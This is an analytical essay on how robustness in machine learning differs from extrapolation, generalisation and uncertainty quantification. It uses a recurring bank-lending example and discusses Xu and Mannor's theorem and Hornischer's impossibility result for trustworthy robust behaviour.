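Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness doesn't reduce to extrapolation, generalisation or uncertainty quantification. Their conclusion seems right, but some of their arguments are much better than others. Advice can fail because the bank retrains its model, prices rise, or too many people follow it, and a statistician might say that these are all one old problem, a model that fails to generalise. If so, defining robustness in terms of a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance adds little beyond new vocabulary.

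### Extrapolation and generalisation

A model extrapolates when it predicts for cases outside the range of its training data. For example, a bank's model extrapolates if all the borrowers it was trained on earned between €20,000 and €80,000 and it scores someone who earns €150,000. With many features, it's hard to say where the range ends. The range could be the data points alone, or the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all (their convex hull). Researchers also disagree about whether today's models mostly extrapolate or interpolate.

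Freiesleben and Grote point out that extrapolation assumes a constant relation between features and outcomes, p(y|x), while robustness can also concern changes in that relation. So extrapolation is at most a special case of robustness. Retraining the bank's model in the first example provides a more direct argument. The applicant had middling ratings of 5 and 5, so neither the old model nor the new one had to extrapolate to score her, but the main reason for her refusal still changed.

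Generalisation usually means low error on new cases from the same population as the training data. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain what learning theory can guarantee about it. If a bank tests a finished model on 1,000 fresh cases, a standard calculation gives at least a 95% chance that the measured accuracy will be within 4.3 percentage points of the true one. This guarantee holds only if the bank uses those cases once. If it keeps picking whichever model does best on them, the measured accuracy will tend to be too high. The guarantee also no longer holds when the population changes, and researchers then have to rely largely on experiments.

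Generalisation is therefore not enough for robustness. Freiesleben and Grote also call generalisation necessary, but this conflicts with their own definition. A model that approves people by tossing a coin generalises poorly, yet it is right half the time in every population, so its accuracy is robust even with a tolerance of zero. Their weaker claim, that analysing robustness is meaningful only once a model generalises well enough, is the better one to keep.

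Even if robustness and generalisation differ, one might predict the other in practice. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues describe earlier findings that models' accuracy on the original population and on a shifted one tend to fall along a straight line. Where this holds, a developer who picks the more accurate model before the shift will usually have the more accurate one afterwards. But the pattern breaks for some shifts, including Gaussian noise added to a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether recourse advice will still be valid after a shift, as Rawal and colleagues' bail data showed.

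Some researchers use "generalisation" more broadly, to include good performance on a different population (out-of-distribution generalisation). Freiesleben and Grote give three reasons to prefer their own concept:

- Nobody has specified which populations count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable.
- Out-of-distribution generalisation concerns only performance.
- It isn't a causal concept, so it gives less guidance on how to improve a model.

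The complaint about missing specifications applies to loose usage but not to the best technical work. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) starts from a set of possible domains, which for a bank might be different years, and a function G(x, e) that turns a case x into the form it would take in domain e. This specifies the shifts exactly if only the features shift. A developer would only need to add a limit on the loss. G also works much like an intervention, so the causal contrast is weaker than it looks.

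The sound argument for distinguishing robustness from generalisation is that generalisation applies only to performance. We can test whether a model's predictions generalise because the data record whether people repaid. The data contain no correct feature attribution for an applicant, so we can test whether an attribution stays the same but not whether it generalises.

### Worst cases and probabilities

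Uncertainty quantification estimates how much a result might vary given what we don't know. It is the closest alternative to robustness because it applies to predictions, performance and explanations alike. Freiesleben and Grote say that it covers every possible scenario, weights each by its likelihood and produces an estimate. Robustness covers only the scenarios in its domain, weights them equally and gives a yes-or-no answer.

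The earlier worked example had three shifts and a tolerance of 0.1. Suppose the bank now gives each shift a probability.

| Shift | Change in the explanation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A phone app brings in younger applicants | 0.05 | 60% |
| Another year of repayment records arrives | 0.09 | 35% |
| Interest rates rise sharply | 0.30 | 5% |

The explanation is expected to change by about 0.08 and has a 95% chance of staying within the tolerance. It still isn't robust, because one shift in the domain moves it outside the tolerance.

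Of the three differences, only the one between taking the maximum and taking an average is substantive. The other two are matters of presentation. The bank could give every scenario outside the domain a probability of zero, and it could turn the verdict into a number by reporting the smallest tolerance at which the explanation would be robust, which is 0.30.

Much of the research on recourse falls between robustness and generalisation. BetaRCE, for example, gives a yes-or-no result but allows a small share of the admissible models to reject the recommendation. Such a share doesn't show whether failures happen together, which matters to a lender. If 95% of recommendations survive, one applicant in twenty might fail every year, or every applicant might fail in one year out of twenty. The average is the same, but in the second case the bank breaks all its promises at once, probably during a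 recession.

Freiesleben and Grote recommend robustness for judging a whole model, because probabilities for future populations are often unavailable or meaningless. Uncertainty estimates suit single predictions, where a person can overrule the model when its uncertainty is high. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, partly address the missing probabilities by drawing many small random samples from the training data and treating each as a possible shifted environment. Their uncertainty estimates under shift are substantially better than those of existing methods. A small sample of past borrowers might by chance contain mostly young people, so the method can prepare a model for a younger population. But like other methods that resample old data, it can't reliably prepare a model for a change in what predicts repayment.

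### A theorem that seems to disagree

Xu and Mannor (2010) prove in *Robustness and Generalization* that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". This sounds like the reduction that Freiesleben and Grote reject.

Xu and Mannor divide all possible records into K groups before seeing any data. An algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the trained model's loss on a new record differs by at most ε from its loss on any training record in the same group. One of their examples is majority voting. Suppose a bank sorts applicants into 50 income bands and predicts for each band whatever most of its past borrowers did. Two people in the same band with the same outcome always get the same loss. With 100 groups (50 bands times two outcomes), ε is therefore zero. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

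|error on new cases − error on training data| ≤ ε + M·√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

where M is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training records. For 100,000 borrowers and 95% confidence, the two error rates differ by at most 3.8 percentage points.

Weak robustness compares average losses over samples instead of losses on single records. It requires that, as the data grow, the average loss on nearly every fresh sample exceed the training loss by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. This makes its equivalence to generalisation less surprising. If nearly every fresh sample has a low enough average loss, so does the population, because the loss has an upper limit and the rare bad samples can't add much. Conversely, if the population's loss is low enough, so is the average loss on nearly every large sample, because the two are close.

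All of these samples come from one population. Suppose interest rates rise and most borrowers in the middle bands start to default. The bank's old model is still (100, 0)-robust, since two people in the same band with the same outcome still get the same loss, but its accuracy may drop from 85% to 60%. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the modifier in the theorem is the choice of test sample, and the domain contains only samples that the original population would probably produce. The theorem equates generalisation only with robustness to sampling, and doesn't cover other modifiers or explanations, so the two claims are compatible. Xu and Mannor list mismatched training and test populations as future work, and conjecture that a similar limit would hold with an extra term for the size of the mismatch.

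### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

If robustness is distinct from generalisation, accuracy on shifted data may be the wrong way to measure it. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 people correctly. After their features shift slightly, it corrects its 20 mistakes and makes 20 new ones. Its accuracy is still 80%, but 40 people get a different decision.

*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called Posterior Agreement, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer before and after a shift. In the simplest version, we draw one answer from each set of probabilities and see how often the two match. If the model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying both times, they match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the chance falls to 20% after the shift, they match with probability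 0.26.

The measure doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a lender could use it before repayment records arrive. In tests with adversarial attacks and data from new domains, Carvalho and colleagues found that it distinguished between models better than accuracy did.

The agreement score can't replace accuracy, because a model that makes the same confident but wrong predictions before and after a shift still scores highly. It also covers only covariate shift. When the relation between features and repayment changes, some predictions should change too, so a high score would be a bad sign.

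### Is every model robust to something?

The user chooses the domain, the distance and the tolerance, which Freiesleben and Grote themselves compare to tuning parameters. As the worked example showed, a failing model can pass if the user drops one shift from the domain or raises the tolerance, so a bank with enough freedom in these choices can call any model robust.

A bank that states its tolerance makes its robustness claim testable. "Our explanations are robust" is too vague to be wrong, but an auditor or a competitor can look for a counterexample to "No applicant's scores will move by more than 0.1 when we add another year of records." A reader can also see how little a bank is promising if its tolerance is 0.3. This works only if the bank commits to its tolerance before it runs the test. Choosing a tolerance after seeing the results is the same mistake as choosing a model by its score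 on the test data.

But a testable claim may still cover the wrong shifts. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky distinguish two inferences. People predict that the setting where they will use a model resembles its training data, and the model generalises from that data. The model's generalisation is useful only if the people's prediction is right. Past experience can't show that such predictions are reliable without assuming that the future will resemble the past, so the justification is circular.

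Their solution comes from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. We combine several forecasting methods, giving more weight to those that have done better so far, so we don't have to prove that any one of them is reliable. After n rounds with m methods, the combination's success rate is at most 1.78·√(ln m / n) below that of the best method. For a bank with four ways of forecasting the next shift and one update a year, the gap could be as much as 66 percentage points after ten years and 21 after a hundred. The proof needs no assumption about the future, but it guarantees very little for a bank that updates once a year, and the best of the four methods could still be bad.

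### A chain of similar applicants

Hornischer asks how much robustness a model can have, and proves that some natural demands for it are too strong. He writes φ for a behaviour of the model, such as approving an applicant. The model shows φ *robustly* for an applicant if it shows φ for everyone relevantly similar to her. A *trustworthy* behaviour must be robust wherever it occurs, so if approvals are trustworthy, everyone relevantly similar to an approved applicant must also be approved.

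In a simple example, a bank has 401 applicants who differ only in income, from €20,000 to €60,000 in steps of €100. It approves anyone who earns at least €40,000, and two applicants count as similar if their incomes differ by less than €150. The bank approves the person earning €60,000, so for its approvals to be trustworthy, it must also approve the person earning €59,900, then the one earning €59,800, and, after 400 steps, the one earning €20,000. The bank refuses that last applicant, so its approvals aren't trustworthy. The only rules that pass this test are approving everyone and refusing everyone.

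This simple version needs a chain of small steps between any two applicants. The main theorem drops that assumption and uses four principles instead:

- **Factivity.** If the model robustly approves someone, it approves her.
- **Robustness.** Whenever the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- **Countermodels.** If a trustworthy behaviour is absent somewhere, it is robustly absent somewhere. A bank that refuses anyone must have at least one refused applicant whom nobody similar can embarrass by being approved.
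- **Moore-closure.** If approval is trustworthy, so is the fact that the model can't be tricked into approval. A model can be tricked at an applicant if it refuses her but approves someone similar.

Together they leave no boundary between approved and refused applicants, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose the model can be tricked at some applicant. By Moore-closure, "can't be tricked" is a trustworthy behaviour, and here it is absent. By Countermodels, it must then be robustly absent at some applicant, so the model can be tricked at her and at everyone similar to her. The model therefore refuses all of them. But it can be tricked at her only if it approves someone similar, which is a contradiction. So no refused applicant is similar to an approved one, and any trustworthy behaviour that holds for one applicant holds for everyone similar.

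The argument adapts a result known as Fitch's paradox, according to which, if every truth could be known, every truth would already be known.

### Three ways to read "robust"

Hornischer compares three definitions of robustness and asks what each has to give up.

| Definition | The model robustly approves an applicant if | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | it approves everyone within a fixed distance of her | Any boundary between people linked by small steps |
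| Non-uniform | it approves everyone within some distance of her, however small | Countermodels |
| Probabilistic | the approved share of similar people, with closer ones counting more, exceeds a threshold | Factivity in general, and Countermodels in his example |

The income example uses the uniform definition, which satisfies all four principles, so the result applies to it. This does no harm if the approved and refused groups are far apart, because no chain of small steps then connects them, but there is rarely such a gap between incomes.

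Under the non-uniform definition, a bank that approves everyone above €40,000 can call its approvals trustworthy, because every approved applicant has some margin. For an applicant on €40,001, that margin is just under €1. The refusals don't pass, because a person on exactly €40,000 would be approved after the slightest rise. Hornischer thinks this definition is too weak. A typical neural network's output changes smoothly with its input, so any such network that approves above a strict cut-off would count as robust, however poor its training. The definition also accepts margins smaller than a cent, which are no use to anybody.

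The probabilistic definition replaces the fixed distance with a gradual measure of similarity. Suppose similarity follows a bell curve around an applicant's income with a standard deviation of €1,000, and the threshold is 70%. The bank with the €40,000 cut-off then robustly approves people who earn more than about €40,524. People who earn between €40,000 and that amount are approved, but not robustly, so approval as a whole still isn't trustworthy.

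Hornischer's own example avoids this by giving an applicant a lot of weight in her own neighbourhood. There are two possible inputs, a and b, the model approves only a, and the threshold for robustness is two-thirds. Input a has three-quarters of the weight in its own neighbourhood, so its approval is robust. The weight around b is split evenly between the two inputs, so refusal is robust at neither input and Countermodels fails. Hornischer considers the probabilistic definition a promising middle way but leaves open whether it is satisfactory. A bank that adopted it would also have to defend its choice of weights.

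### What the result implies for explanations

The proof assumes so little about robustness that it still works when Hornischer replaces "the model shows φ robustly" with "we can explain why the model shows φ". Factivity then requires explanations to be faithful, and a behaviour belongs to the trustworthy set if we can explain it whenever it occurs. He argues that we should again drop the Countermodels principle, and concludes that "the absence of some explainable behavior is inexplicable".

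This is less bad for a refused applicant than it sounds, because ordinary refusals can still have explanations. The proof shows that a peculiar combination is inexplicable, namely that the bank refused her *and* nobody can explain the refusal. Explaining that combination would mean explaining the refusal, which contradicts its second part.

The all-or-nothing outcome is also much less worrying on this reading. A bank that could explain every approval and every refusal would satisfy all four principles, and "triviality" would mean that nothing was left unexplained. Hornischer expects real models to fall short of this, which is plausible for large neural networks but less so for a short linear formula. Either way, the result is about whether an explanation exists for the present model, and it doesn't show whether that explanation will still hold for the next one.

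### Does a limited domain break the chain?

Freiesleben and Grote require robustness only within a limited domain, but making the permitted changes smaller doesn't avoid the problem, because every step in the chain is already small. If only people within €15 of each other count as similar, the chain has 4,000 steps of €10 instead of 400 steps of €100, assuming there are applicants at those incomes.

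Leaving out everyone who earns between €38,000 and €42,000 would break the chain, but these are real applicants, and a small change matters most for them.

Their definition blocks the chain for a different reason. It compares the target's value after a change with its value now, so the starting point stays fixed. A bank can claim that its approval of the person on €60,000 would survive a €100 drop in her income without claiming that its approval of the person on €59,900 would survive another. The contradiction appears only when the bank makes the same claim about every approval. The theorem doesn't prevent a recourse method from finding a safe target for each applicant. Some approved people near the boundary will always be unsafe, but the bank can identify them.

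The chain can also run through models, since Hornischer allows a state to include the model's parameters as well as the applicant's features. Suppose a bank approves ratings of at least 2, and each update may raise the cut-off by up to 0.1. The bank can promise an applicant with a rating of 2.5 that her approval will hold through the next five updates. It can't promise that every approval, under every future model, will hold through the following update. That would preserve her approval through every update, but six updates could raise the cut-off to 2.6. To keep the promise, the bank would have to stop raising its cut-off.

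Explanations with numerical scores differ slightly because small changes can add up even when each one stays within the tolerance. If income's score may fall by 0.1 at each yearly update, it can drop from 0.8 to 0.2 in six years while the bank truthfully reports each year that its explanations stayed within the tolerance. An applicant who needs six years to follow the advice would need the bank to promise that later explanations will stay within a set tolerance of the one she was originally given.
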